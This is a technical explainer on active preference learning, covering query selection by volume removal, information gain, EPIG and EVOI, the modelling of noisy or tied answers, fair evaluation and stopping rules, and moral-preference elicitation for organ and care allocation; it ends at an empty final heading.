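People can show a car how they drive, but not always how they would like to be driven. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) therefore presents a method that learns from comparisons between two trajectories, each a sequence of positions and movements. Sadigh's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method in full. Both trajectories in a query start from the same traffic situation, and the other car moves the same way in both. A trajectory's utility is a weighted sum of five features, which are distance from the road's edge, position in the lane, speed, heading and distance from the other car. The learner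 starts with a uniform distribution over the possible weights and uses the Bradley–Terry model for the answers.

The acquisition function is volume removal. After each answer, the learner multiplies the probability of each candidate set of weights by the probability that candidate gave to the answer. Before rescaling, the results sum to less than one, and the shortfall is the volume removed. If the averaged forecast for "A" is m, the answer "A" removes 1 − m and the answer "B" removes m. The method maximises the smaller of these two amounts, so it chooses the question with m closest to 50%, which is the same rule as uncertainty sampling.

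Sadigh and colleagues' method synthesises each query instead of choosing it from an existing list. It uses continuous optimisation to adjust the cars' starting positions, the other car's movements and the two trajectories being compared. In simulations, the learned weights were significantly closer to the true ones than when the learner used randomly generated traffic situations or searched a fixed set of queries.

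Synthesis helped because the space of possible trajectories is large. Sadigh also ran a version in which the learner could choose any difference in the five features, without having to find two trajectories that would produce it. Active selection still helped, but synthesis no longer beat choosing from a fixed set. A fixed set can cover a five-dimensional space fairly well, and choosing from it does not get stuck at a local optimum.

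Synthesis also makes the person wait while the computer prepares the next question. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) instead generated 500,000 random questions once and chose from them ten at a time. Choosing in batches required more answers than choosing one question at a time, but the person spent less time waiting.

### Why volume removal can favour a useless question

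Suppose the learner shows the same trajectory twice and asks which is better. Every candidate set of weights gives each answer a 50% chance, so m is 50% and the answer removes half the volume. Bıyık and colleagues prove that no two-option query can remove more on average. The expected volume removed is

m(1 − m) + (1 − m)m = 2m(1 − m)

which is never more than one half.

If both answers are equally likely under every candidate, the learner learns nothing from the response, because it halves every candidate's probability and rescaling restores the original values. Removing volume always provides information when answers are noise-free, because it rules candidates out, but noisy answers can remove volume without changing the candidates' relative probabilities.

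Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues argue that this was because the optimiser often failed to find the best-scoring query and stopped at a local optimum, where the two trajectories were at least different.

They replaced volume removal with information gain, the same quantity BALD uses. A question that compares a trajectory with itself then scores zero, the lowest possible score, because the answer is all response noise. Information gain takes about as long to compute as volume removal. Zhou and Biyik still call information gain the state of the art for reward models with few parameters.

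### Testing the questions on people

Bıyık and colleagues first compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. They created 100 simulated users with random weights and measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true ones. Information gain learned faster on every task. It also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially early on, and slightly fewer than random queries. The simulated users followed the same answer model that the learner used, so the simulations could not show whether real people would find the questions easier.

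The researchers then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. After every question, they rated how easy it had been on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the two trajectories apart.

People rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier on all three tasks. Volume removal produced several questions whose options they could not tell apart, and the difference from information gain was significant for driving and tossing. After those two tasks, participants watched two trajectories, each optimised for the weights one method had learned, and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

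This is good evidence against volume removal but weaker evidence for active learning in general, because the participants answered no random questions. The simulations suggest that random questions are much easier than those from volume removal, so a comparison with random questions might have shown only a small gap in ease.

### When extra noise changes the better question

Information gain favours questions that people can answer only if the answer model includes how difficult they are to answer. In the example of the robot reaching for a plate, the owner's preferred speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 m/s, and the owner prefers whichever reach is closer to it. Comparing 4.9 with 5.1 m/s tests whether the preferred speed is above 5 m/s, while comparing 1 with 6 m/s tests whether it is above 3.5 m/s.

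| Query | Error rate | Forecast for the faster reach | Its entropy | Models' average entropy | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 10% | 50% | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 1 or 6 m/s | 10% | 62% | 0.958 | 0.469 | 0.489 |
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 40% | 50% | 1 | 0.971 | 0.029 |

If the learner assumes a 10% error rate for every question, the close pair scores higher because it divides the range evenly. With a more realistic error rate of 40% for the close pair, the other question scores 17 times as high as the close pair. The other question moves ahead once the close pair's error rate passes about 11%. Uncertainty sampling and volume removal would choose the close pair at either error rate, because the predicted probability of each answer stays at 50%.

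The assumed error rate also affects how much the learner infers from the answer. After one answer about the close pair, a learner that assumes 10% errors assigns a 90% probability to the preferred speed being on the side of 5 m/s that the answer indicates, when it should assign only 60%.

A Bradley–Terry model can represent this by letting the consistency β, which multiplies the utility difference, vary with the query x as well as the annotator. At a tie, the Fisher information is proportional to β², so halving β cuts the information to a quarter.

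Repeating some questions helps set β(x). With a 10% error rate, two independent answers to the same question agree 82% of the time, and with a 40% error rate, only 52% of the time. The repeats should be far enough apart that people don't answer from memory.

A question can sometimes give an even split and still be easy to answer. Comparing 2 with 8 m/s also tests whether the preferred speed is above 5 m/s, and the owner can easily see the difference.

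### "About equal" and "skip"

Another approach is to let people say that two options are about equal. Bıyık and colleagues use an answer model with a threshold δ, the smallest utility difference that a person can readily perceive:

P("A") = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − Δ))

P("B") = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + Δ))

Here Δ is the utility of A minus the utility of B, and "about equal" gets the remaining probability. If δ is zero, nothing remains and the model is Bradley–Terry again. Bıyık and colleagues set δ to 1, which gives these probabilities:

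| Utility difference | "A" | "About equal" | "B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| 3 | 88% | 10% | 2% |

An "about equal" answer is evidence that the utility difference is small. Under this model, offering it as a third option raises the Fisher information by 15% at a tie and more than doubles it at a difference of 3. Near ties are still the most informative questions, but the ratio of the information at a tie to that at a difference of 3 falls from about 5.5 to 2.7.

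The third option also prevents the useless comparison of a trajectory with itself from getting the highest volume-removal score, but only by a small margin. With δ at 1, that comparison scores 0.64, and the maximum for three answers is 0.67. In the simulations, learning was still faster with information gain than with volume removal when both used the third option.

People differ in how readily they call a tie, so the learner may not know the threshold δ. Bıyık and colleagues simulated users with thresholds between 0 and 2 and had the learner estimate each user's threshold along with the weights. Estimating the threshold worked less well than knowing it, but better than forcing users to choose.

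A "skip" button needs a different likelihood from an "about equal" button, because someone may skip when the options are equally good, when they don't understand them, or when they want to finish sooner. If the chance of skipping doesn't depend on the person's utilities, every candidate model gives the skip the same probability, and the posterior should not change. If people skip mainly when the options are close, ignoring skips loses information. Bıyık and colleagues tested this by discarding the "about equal" answers of simulated users, which slowed learning on three tasks and hardly changed it on the fourth.

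Discarding ties can also bias the estimates. When δ is 1 and the true utility difference is 1, people who choose an option pick the better one 81% of the time. A plain Bradley–Terry model predicts 73%, so fitting it to these answers gives an estimated difference of about 1.4. An interface with separate buttons for "about equal" and "can't judge" lets the learner use the first answer and ignore the second.

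### Putting a price on each question

A learner can also take the cost of a question into account directly. Bıyık and colleagues subtract it from the information gain:

net score = information gain − cost

The penalty for asking a question might represent how long it takes to answer or how hard the options are to interpret, and the designer has to express it in bits. In one set of simulations, the researchers gave a lower penalty to pairs that differed mainly in one feature, reasoning that people can interpret them more easily. The learner stops asking once every remaining question has a negative net score. After the researchers tuned the penalties on 100 simulated users, this rule stopped close to the best point for 100 others.

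Bıyık and colleagues present the stopping rule as optimal, but their proof treats the later questions as fixed in advance. Stopping can be a mistake if the learner can choose its second question after hearing the first answer. Suppose a diner's favourite is equally likely to be any of four dishes, two Italian and two Thai. Asking which cuisine they prefer gives 1 bit and costs 1.05. Asking whether one particular dish is their favourite gives 0.81 bits and costs 0.85. Both questions have a negative net score, so under the rule the learner asks nothing. But if the learner asks about the cuisine and then about one dish from the chosen cuisine, it gets 2 bits for a cost of 1.90.

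If a project has a fixed number of paid hours, it makes sense to divide the information from each question by the time it takes, rather than subtract a penalty for time. Suppose one question gives 0.5 bits in 20 seconds and another gives 0.3 bits in 8 seconds. The shorter question gives 50% more information per second. If the designer instead subtracts 0.01 bits for each second, the longer question scores higher, at 0.30 against 0.22.

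*Beyond Labels* (2026) chooses questions by their information rate, using measured response times to estimate how long each question takes to answer. It covers questions in which people select items from a set or rank them. The timing data came from 83 online participants for selection and 63 for ranking. Average selection time rose roughly linearly with set size. With human answers about the aesthetic quality of images, accuracy improved faster with richer questions.

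Choosing the best of four options can give up to 2 bits of information, twice the maximum for a pair, so larger questions can be worth the extra time. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, participants spent longer on each list than on each pair, but the time per item did not differ significantly. Teams should time their own questions before choosing a format, because reading four long chatbot replies is much more work than looking at four words or images.

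### Designing a pair that people can judge

*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) includes the difficulty of a comparison in its model of how people answer, then constructs the best pair of options for that model. The method, Info-Synth, estimates a person's ideal point, which is the combination of features the person likes best, and assumes that the person prefers options closer to it.

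Let a and b be the squared distances from the ideal point to options A and B. Each distance comes with a random error in proportion to its size, which gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b − a) / (σ₀ √(a² + b²))))

where σ₀ sets the overall noise level. When the options are nearly identical, b − a is small, so the answer is close to a coin flip. When both options are far from the ideal point, the errors are large and can hide the difference between them. For an owner whose ideal speed is 6 m/s, with σ₀ at 0.5, the model predicts these choices:

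| Query | Chance of choosing the faster reach |
|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 63% |
| 4 or 6 m/s | 88% |
| 0 or 10 m/s | 73% |

In a model with constant noise, the last answer would be the most certain, because its difference in squared distance is the largest. Nadagouda and colleagues argue that people have no common basis for comparing very different options. This is plausible for a choice between two unfamiliar holidays, but less so when one option is clearly terrible.

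Info-Synth constructs a pair in three steps:

1. Put the midpoint between the two options at the current estimate of the ideal point, so that the forecast is 50/50.
2. Separate the options in the direction in which the estimate is most uncertain.
3. Search for the separation that makes the person's answer as predictable as possible if the ideal point were known.

With only one feature, a rough formula puts each option one standard deviation from the estimate. For a preferred speed between 0 and 10 m/s, it compares about 2.1 with 7.9 m/s, which is an easy question. But the separation shrinks as the learner becomes more certain. Once the standard deviation falls to 0.1 m/s, the formula proposes 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, the pair that nobody could tell apart. The model has no smallest noticeable difference, because its errors depend only on the ratio of the two distances. A designer could add a minimum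 separation, or a threshold like Bıyık and colleagues' δ.

Synthesis avoids scoring every pair in a collection, which is slow because 500 items form 124,750 pairs. In tests with synthetic data, Nadagouda and colleagues drew new ideal points for each of five trials and asked up to 100 questions. With four features, Info-Synth estimated the ideal point more accurately than random synthesis. It was about as accurate as an earlier synthesis method when σ₀ was 0.001 and clearly more accurate when σ₀ was 0.1, although the earlier method was designed for a different answer model. Info-Synth was also more accurate than searching all pairs of 500 existing items, since the best pair might not be among them.

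Many projects can ask only about existing items. A point in a language model's feature space, for example, may not correspond to any readable text. Replacing each synthesised option with its nearest real item can make the query less informative, because the new pair may differ in another direction. Nadagouda and colleagues instead look for real pairs that preserve the midpoint and the difference between the options, and calculate the information gain only for the most promising pairs. When there are few features, they use a more exact filter that estimates how much information each substitution would lose. With ten features and 100 items, this filter matched a full search in less time, while a method based on nearest neighbours stopped improving.

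They tested the simpler filter on human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The three annotators had made 1,874, 1,010 and 837 comparisons. The learner described each summary with 128 features and estimated one ideal point per annotator. Fully scoring only 60% or 20% of the pairs gave accuracy comparable to scoring all of them and took much less time per question. The 20% version was faster but needed somewhat more answers to reach similar accuracy. These results support the filter more than the answer model, because the search that scored all pairs also used information gain.

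In the last experiment, the learner tuned three settings that control how a simulated wheeled robot follows a path. Info-Synth had the lowest tracking error in all four tests, although searching a pool came close in some. A program chose between the robot's paths in place of a human engineer. It almost always chose the better path when one was much better, and chose almost at random when they were similar, so the experiment did not test whether people also struggle with very different options.

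## Deciding what the answers should improve, and testing that they do

The best question depends on what the model is for, because even an informative, easily answered question is wasted if the answer concerns something that will never matter. Transport economists want to know the value of time, which is a parameter of the model, so BALD suits them. A company may instead want to predict what its customers will choose among the options they face. Expected predictive information gain (EPIG) measures progress towards that goal. The goal is close to Zhao and Jun's aim of getting the sign of every comparison right. Someone who only has to pick one good option can use the expected value of information (EVOI), which measures how much an answer should improve that choice.

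### One traveller, three best questions

Suppose a booking app can ask a traveller one question before it buys a ticket. Three of the traveller's preferences are uncertain: a berth or a seat on night trains, a quiet or an ordinary carriage, and a direct train or a cheaper one with a change. One answer in ten is wrong. The traveller's route has no night trains. Of the choices they will face on it, three quarters are between carriages and a quarter are between direct trains and trains with a change. Booking the wrong type of carriage leaves them $2 worse off, and booking the wrong type of train leaves them $30 worse off.

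| Question | Probability of the likelier preference | BALD (bits) | EPIG (bits) | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berth or seat | 50% | 0.531 | 0 | $0 |
| Quiet or ordinary | 70% | 0.456 | 0.197 | $0.40 |
| Direct or a change | 80% | 0.358 | 0.047 | $3.00 |

BALD is highest for the berth, because that is what the app knows least about, although no train on the route has one.

EPIG brings in a second question, x*, drawn at random from those that will come up later. If y* is the answer to x*, then

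EPIG(x) = average over x* and y of (H[y* | x*, D] − H[y* | x*, x, y, D])

The score is how much an answer now should reduce uncertainty about a later answer. An answer about carriages should reduce uncertainty about a later choice of carriage by 0.262 bits. Three quarters of the later choices are about carriages, so the score is 0.197 bits.

EVOI is measured in utility:

EVOI(x) = average over y of (best expected utility after answer y) − best expected utility now

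Asking about the connection raises the app's chance of booking the right one from 80% to 90%, which is worth an average of 10% of $30, or $3. Asking about the carriage raises the chance of booking the right one from 70% to 90%, but this is worth an average of only 20% of $2, or 40 cents.

### Predicting the choices that will come up

BALD ignores relevance, which does the most damage when the list of candidates is long and varied. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, which introduced EPIG, shows this with a Gaussian process classifier and a pool of 100,000 unlabelled points. Over 50 labels, averaged across 100 runs, BALD did far worse than random selection, while EPIG still performed well. BALD kept choosing points at the extremes, where the model was uncertain but there were few test cases. Its accuracy fell as the pool grew, even though the pool and the test cases came from the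 same distribution, because a larger pool contains more unusual points. A hotel site with a million listings will include some treehouses and houseboats, and BALD may use its questions on them.

EPIG's lead was also large when the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits, and smaller when the pool matched the task. EPIG still did well when the researchers drew x* from the pool itself, so a project can use it without knowing exactly which questions will arise. In linear models, learning about the parameters usually improves predictions everywhere, so EPIG has a smaller advantage. The exception is learning about the parameter for a feature, like the berth, that never varies in practice.

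To compute EPIG from K sampled models, the learner averages q_k(x) × q_k(x*) over the models to estimate the probability that both questions are answered "A". It does the same for the other three combinations of answers, then measures how far these probabilities are from those expected if the answers were independent. With 100 later questions, this takes about 100 times as much arithmetic as BALD, but no retraining.

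*When, Where, How* (2026) computes EPIG without sampling models by using a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained to predict missing labels in tables. The learner adds the candidate question to the table with each possible answer in turn and observes how the other predictions change. Researchers have also adapted EPIG to medicine, where *Causal-EPIG* (2025) uses it to estimate how treatment effects differ between people. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), clinicians compare pairs of treatment outcomes, and the target distribution is the group of patients doctors will have to make decisions about. The method fixes the number of questions in advance because clinicians have little time.

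### Finding one good option

A shop only needs to find an item that the customer will like. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) therefore measure success by regret, the gap in utility between a customer's favourite item and the recommended one. They argue that often only a small part of what a learner could find out about a customer affects the recommendation.

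Choosing questions by EVOI takes a lot of computation, because a million items form about 500 billion pairs, and for each pair the learner must find the best item after each answer. Vendrov and colleagues let the features of the two items take any values, even if no such items exist, and adjust them step by step to raise the EVOI. They then replace the pair with the two real items that the learner would recommend, one for each answer. Viappiani and Boutilier proved in 2010 that this replacement never lowers the EVOI if answers are error-free. A good question for this purpose therefore compares two items that the learner could each end up recommending.

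On synthetic data with 5,000 items, the method reduced regret from 10.45 to 1.0 in five questions, while three simpler methods needed seven. With 1,682 films from the MovieLens dataset, one of the simpler methods did slightly better, cutting regret by about 90% in five questions. It draws two utility functions from the posterior and asks the person to compare the film that scores highest under each. The new method needed six questions, as did an exhaustive search for the pair with the highest EVOI, which took more than a day to run.

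The exhaustive search was ahead after two questions and then lost its lead, probably because EVOI accounts for only the next answer. Suppose the app is 95% sure that the traveller prefers direct trains. One contrary answer would lower this to 68%, so the app would still book the direct train, and the question has an EVOI of zero. Two contrary answers would lower it to 19% and change the booking, so asking twice is worth 93 cents on average.

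With 200,000 books from Goodreads, random questions did much worse than the other methods. Vendrov and colleagues suspect that most pairs of books were too similar, or the users too alike. Their own method fell behind when it started from pairs designed to split the possible users evenly, and caught up when it started from the simple method's pairs. Simulated users gave all the answers, and BALD was not tested.

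Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, did compare a decision-based score with BALD. In their setting, an engineer wants the best design for, say, a car, and each design has several outcomes, such as weight and crash safety. Testing a design is slow, so the learner asks the engineer to compare possible outcomes and uses the answers to decide which designs to test. It picks the pair with the highest expected utility of the best option (EUBO):

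EUBO(A, B) = average over the posterior of the larger of u(A) and u(B)

Lin and colleagues prove that, with error-free answers, the pair with the highest EUBO also has the highest EVOI. EUBO is much easier to compute because the learner doesn't have to work out its best choice after each possible answer. If each felt value has a random error of standard deviation λ, as in the probit model, the EVOI of the pair with the highest EUBO is at most 0.43λ below the highest EVOI possible with error-free answers.

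For example, two hostels might each have an expected utility of 0, with a standard deviation of 2 for the difference between them, while two good hotels each have an expected utility of 3, with a standard deviation of 1 for the difference. BALD scores the hostel comparison higher, at 0.54 bits against 0.28, even though nobody would book either hostel. EUBO scores the hotel comparison higher, at 3.40 against 0.80.

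In the simulations, the decision maker chose the worse option 10% of the time. EUBO did at least as well as every other method on all four main problems. BALD did nearly as well when it compared only outcomes that some design could plausibly achieve. Methods that searched a wider range of outcomes, including EUBO, tended to do worse because many of their questions were about impossible designs. BALD with a better list of candidates may therefore provide much of the benefit of a decision-based score.

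### When the extra computation pays

In pilot studies at Meta, data scientists and engineers averaged 8 to 13 seconds per comparison. At 10 seconds each, a rule that needs 60 questions instead of 75 saves 150 seconds, or 2.5 seconds for each question asked. Vendrov and colleagues' main method takes about that long or slightly longer to choose a pair from a million items, so waiting would use up all the time saved. Methods that plan further ahead can take several minutes per question, which Lin and colleagues considered impractical for a live session. A rule that needs fewer questions could still save time if each answer takes seven minutes, as with the long chatbot replies that CH-Wang and colleagues timed, or if the computer can prepare the next question for both possible answers while the person is still reading.

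EPIG and EVOI are most useful when many candidate questions are irrelevant to the goal. If a linear model has a few weights and all of them matter, BALD will probably do about as well with less work. BALD is also the safer choice when nobody yet knows how the model will be used, since answers collected to choose one hotel may not help much in choosing the next.

### A fair test

A claim that active learning saves answers needs a test along these lines:

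1. Choose the acquisition function, the model and all settings in advance.
2. Draw a held-out set at random from the comparisons the model will have to predict, and never train on it.
3. Run the active learner and the random baseline with the same opening questions and the same number of answers.
4. Repeat both with different random seeds, which change the opening questions and the model's starting values.
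5. Report how many answers each needs to reach a fixed accuracy, along with the computing time.

The first step rules out choosing the best method after seeing the results. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) tested uncertainty sampling, query by committee and a version of BALD on four text classification datasets. At least one of these methods beat random selection in 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and training-set size. But a real project has to commit to one method, and individual methods beat random selection only 60.9% of the time. The results also depended on details such as which standard word vectors the models started from. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (2025) studies the effects of such settings in a large grid of experiments.

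Several seeds are necessary because results vary between runs. If the gap between the two learners has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across runs, the average gap over ten runs has a standard error of about 1 point, and 100 runs reduce that to 0.3. Lowell and colleagues used ten runs, and Lin and colleagues used 100 for their first experiment and 30 for the longer ones. The held-out set also needs to be large, because an accuracy of 70% measured on 500 comparisons has a standard error of 2 points.

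Noise in the held-out answers makes any gain in accuracy look smaller. If 10% of those answers are wrong, a perfect model scores only 90%, and a true improvement of 5 points appears as 4.

Comparing how many answers each method needs to reach the same accuracy is usually more informative than comparing their accuracy after a fixed number of answers. Suppose the random baseline reaches 74% accuracy with 200 answers and 75% with 300. An active learner that reaches 75% with 200 answers is only one point ahead, but it needs a third fewer answers to reach 75%. When the goal is a decision, the test should measure regret instead of accuracy. For language models, the reward model and the fine-tuned chatbot need separate tests.

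A live project can rarely run the full test, because the random baseline would use up the answers that active learning is meant to save. A reasonable compromise is to run the test on an existing dataset, then choose perhaps one question in ten at random during the real project to get a small unbiased sample of answers.

### Chosen answers are a biased sample

Suppose 80% of comparisons are easy and a model gets 5% of those wrong, while 20% are hard and it gets 40% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is 12%. If 80% of the comparisons an active learner chooses are hard, the model's error rate on the chosen comparisons is 33%. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) reports the same effect on images of digits, where a BALD-like rule chose the examples and a plain average over them overstated the model's error.

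Training biases the estimate in the opposite direction, because a model fits the answers it was trained on better than new ones. The two errors can cancel out, so a plausible error rate on the learner's own data is weak evidence that the estimate is reliable.

Importance weights correct for the choice of questions by weighting each answer in inverse proportion to the chance of choosing its question. In the example, easy comparisons make up 80% of all comparisons but only 20% of the data, so each easy one counts four times and each hard one counts a quarter. With these weights, the error rate is 12% again.

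Weighting can make the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted answers can dominate it. Here, 100 weighted answers give about as precise an estimate of the error rate as 64 random ones. Weighting can instead increase precision if the learner oversamples hard comparisons only moderately. If 40% of the questions were hard comparisons, the variance would be about a quarter lower than with random questions.

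Weights require every remaining question to have some chance of selection. BALD normally takes the question with the highest score, which leaves the others with no chance at all. Farquhar and colleagues suggest drawing questions at random with higher probabilities for higher scores, or asking a completely random question some of the time. For a pool of N questions and M answers, the weight of the m-th answer is then

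v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1)

where q_m is the probability with which the learner picked that question. If it picks uniformly, every weight is 1. With 1,000 questions and 100 answers, a first question chosen with probability 1 in 100 gets a weight of 0.19, while one chosen with probability 1 in 5,000 gets 4.6. The formula corrects only for the choice of questions, so it does not make training data safe for evaluation.

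Whether to use the weights in training depends on the model. MacKay argued that a Bayesian learner needs no correction, because the posterior depends on the answers and not on why the learner asked for them. But *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) warns that when none of the candidate models is right, some active learners may never reach the best available predictor, even with unlimited labels. Farquhar and colleagues found that weighting improved linear regression, which was too simple to fit their data exactly, but slightly worsened neural networks with about 80,000 parameters, apparently because the additional hard examples had been counteracting overfitting. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) also lists added variance as a drawback of weighting. It therefore makes sense to train large reward models without the weights unless a test shows that they help.

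### Reusing the answers with another model

People's answers are often still used after the model that chose the questions has been replaced. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) discusses this as the "test of time", a term from Burr Settles's 2009 survey of active learning. A new model may be uncertain about different things and learn less from those answers than from answers to randomly chosen questions.

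Lowell and colleagues tested whether examples chosen by one type of model help train another. These examples beat randomly selected ones in only 37.5% of cases. In one task, models classified sentences as objective or subjective. With a tenth of the pool labelled, a recurrent neural network reached 84.1% accuracy when trained on examples it had chosen itself, 82.9% on random examples, and 82.7% on examples chosen by either a support vector machine or a convolutional network. Transfer worked better for finding names in text, where actively chosen data consistently beat random data, even when a different model had chosen it.

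These models are old and differ widely from one another. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) found that moving data between pretrained language models is generally reasonable. Still, a team that expects to replace its model should include some random questions and record each question's selection probability, because it can't calculate the importance weights later without those probabilities.

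### When to stop

More answers are worth collecting as long as they save more than they cost. Pullar-Strecker, Dost and colleagues (2021), in *Hitting the Target*, express this as

total cost = (1 − accuracy) × predictions × cost per mistake + answers × cost per answer

Suppose an answer costs $1, a mistake costs 10 cents, and 100 more answers would raise accuracy from 80% to 81%. If the model will make 10,000 predictions, the improvement saves $10, but the answers cost $100. For a million predictions, it saves $1,000.

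The learner can't calculate this exactly, because the benefit of the next answers is unknown. Pullar-Strecker and colleagues compared 13 stopping rules on nine datasets with three types of model, and concluded that no rule is best for every application. One of the rules, stabilising predictions, stops when successive models give nearly the same predictions on a fixed set of examples. The suggested threshold is a kappa of 0.99, which allows about five changes in 1,000 if half the predictions are "A". The examples don't need labels, but *Impact of Stop Sets on Stopping Active Learning for Text Classification* (2022) shows that the choice of examples matters a lot. They should be a large random sample. The questions left in the pool are a poor substitute, because the learner has already removed the ones it rated most informative.

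Stable predictions can also mean that the learner has stopped asking about the comparisons the model gets wrong. Before ending data collection, it is worth testing the model on a few dozen new random comparisons.

When the goal is to make a single choice, the learner can stop once the best question's EVOI is too low to justify asking it. A more cautious learner also checks whether two or three answers together could change the choice.

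### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The active learner starts out behind random selection | Unreliable early posterior | More random opening questions; different prior settings |
| BALD gets worse as the pool grows | Irrelevant or unusual candidates | EPIG, or a pool closer to the real choices |
| Many questions in a batch look alike | Separate scores for each question | BatchBALD, or a reward for variety |
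| People contradict themselves more on chosen questions than on random ones | Options too similar to judge | An error rate that depends on difficulty; an "about equal" button |
| The sampled models agree, but random comparisons reveal many errors | A mistake shared by all the models | More varied models; more random questions |
| Error is much higher on newly chosen questions than on random ones | A normal preference for hard questions | Random held-out data for evaluation |
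| Predictions improve but recommendations don't | Information that doesn't affect the choice | EVOI or EUBO, with regret as the measure |
| The gain disappears with a new model | Questions tailored to the old model | A larger share of random questions |
| The gain appears only with simulated people | Simulated answers that follow the learner's own assumptions | A small trial with real people and a random baseline |

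## Learning moral preferences

In this field, a moral preference is a person's judgement about what should happen to other people, such as which of two patients should get a donated kidney. Researchers collect these judgements to help design rules for hospitals and public agencies. They usually model them as weighted sums of features, as they do with preferences about hotels or trains. These models need not be utilitarian, because the features can include a patient's past crimes or time on the waiting list. Someone has to choose between patients because organs are scarce. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues note in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) that about 95,000 people in the United States were waiting for a kidney in 2019, and only 23,401 transplants took place.

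### Choosing a policy for scarce care

Vayanos and colleagues designed a method that recommends one policy after about ten questions. It keeps every set of weights that fits the answers and scores each policy by its utility under the least favourable set. For each candidate question, the method computes which policy it would recommend after each possible answer and the utility that policy guarantees. It then selects the question whose least helpful answer still gives the highest guarantee. This is similar to EVOI, but uses worst cases instead of averages.

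For example, three policies might have scores from 0 to 1 for lives saved and for equal access. The first scores 1 and 0, the second 0 and 1, and the third 0.45 on both. The person's weights on the two outcomes add up to one. Before any questions, the third policy has the highest guaranteed score, 0.45, because the person could put all the weight on an outcome where the first or second policy scores 0. If the person compares the first two policies, the answer shows which outcome has at least half the weight, and the preferred policy then has a guaranteed score of 0.5. Comparing the first and third might leave the highest guaranteed score at 0.45, so the method asks about the first two. The full method also lets answers contradict the weights by a limited amount.

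In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested this method on 193 online workers, about half of whom said they worked in healthcare. The participants compared policies for allocating critical-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic, from a set of 25 simulated using British data. Each policy had 16 features, such as life-years saved and the survival rate in each of six age groups. Each person answered ten questions chosen by the robust method and ten random ones, with three short puzzles between the two sets. About half the participants answered the random questions first. Everyone then compared the two policies their two sets of answers led to.

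Of the 155 people who preferred one of the two policies, 94 chose the one based on the robust questions and 61 chose the one based on the random questions. Both recommendations came from the same worst-case rule, so only the questions differed. This is good evidence that well-chosen questions can lead to better recommendations than the same number of random ones. But it supports choosing questions with a score based on the final decision, and the researchers did not test BALD or near-tie questions.

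When people compare whole policies, they also don't have to work out how a rule for individual patients would affect a whole country. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) make this argument about donated hearts in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. Their 26 participants, recruited through academic communities, compared possible results for the whole US system, such as the life-years gained per heart and the share of disadvantaged patients who receive one. The learner began with up to 30 questions that cut through the middle of the remaining set of weights. If the result wasn't precise enough, it switched to a method with a proven limit on the expected number of questions.

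The learner needed about 40 questions per person. In simulations, random questions had not reached the same precision after 250. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of people's answers to ten further random questions, or 80% excluding "too close to call" answers. No participant completed the whole process with random questions, so the human results can't show how many answers the method saved.

The precise weights also made only a modest difference to the final policy. In simulations of the US system, a policy optimised for the participants' average weights achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current policy. But a policy that gave each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life-years achieved 92%.

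### Identifying a notion of fairness

Active learning can also help decide between a few rival theories of what someone thinks. *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) considers four definitions of fairness for algorithms that predict crime or skin cancer. Demographic parity requires the algorithm to make positive predictions for the same share of each group, whatever the actual outcomes. The other three require groups to have equal rates of some kind of error, such as missed cases among people who have cancer.

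Each question showed ten people, their actual outcomes, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. The participant said which algorithm was more discriminatory. The learner chose from 9,262 such questions using a fast version of EC², which picks the question expected to most increase the sum of the squared probabilities of the four definitions. This sum is 0.25 when all four are equally likely and 1 when one is certain. EC² is related to BALD but can rank questions differently. For example, if answers are error-free and the definitions are equally likely, the fast version gives the same score to a question that separates one definition from the other three and a question that separates them two and two, while BALD gives them 0.81 bits and 1 bit, respectively.

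In simulations, about 20 chosen questions were enough to identify a person's definition of fairness, compared with at least 600 random ones. The researchers then asked 100 people about each topic, with at most 20 questions per person. The estimated probability that a person's definition was demographic parity exceeded 80% for 80 of the 100 people asked about crime and 73 of the 100 asked about cancer.

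These results depend on which definitions are on the list and how the questions present them. Demographic parity is easy to judge at a glance because it ignores actual outcomes. When Srivastava and colleagues showed participants the relevant rates, already calculated, 17 of 20 still matched demographic parity for crime, but only 9 of 20 did for cancer. When they replaced demographic parity with other definitions, the learner could not confidently match most participants to any of them. Low confidence in every definition suggests that the right one may be missing from the list.

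### How often people change their answers

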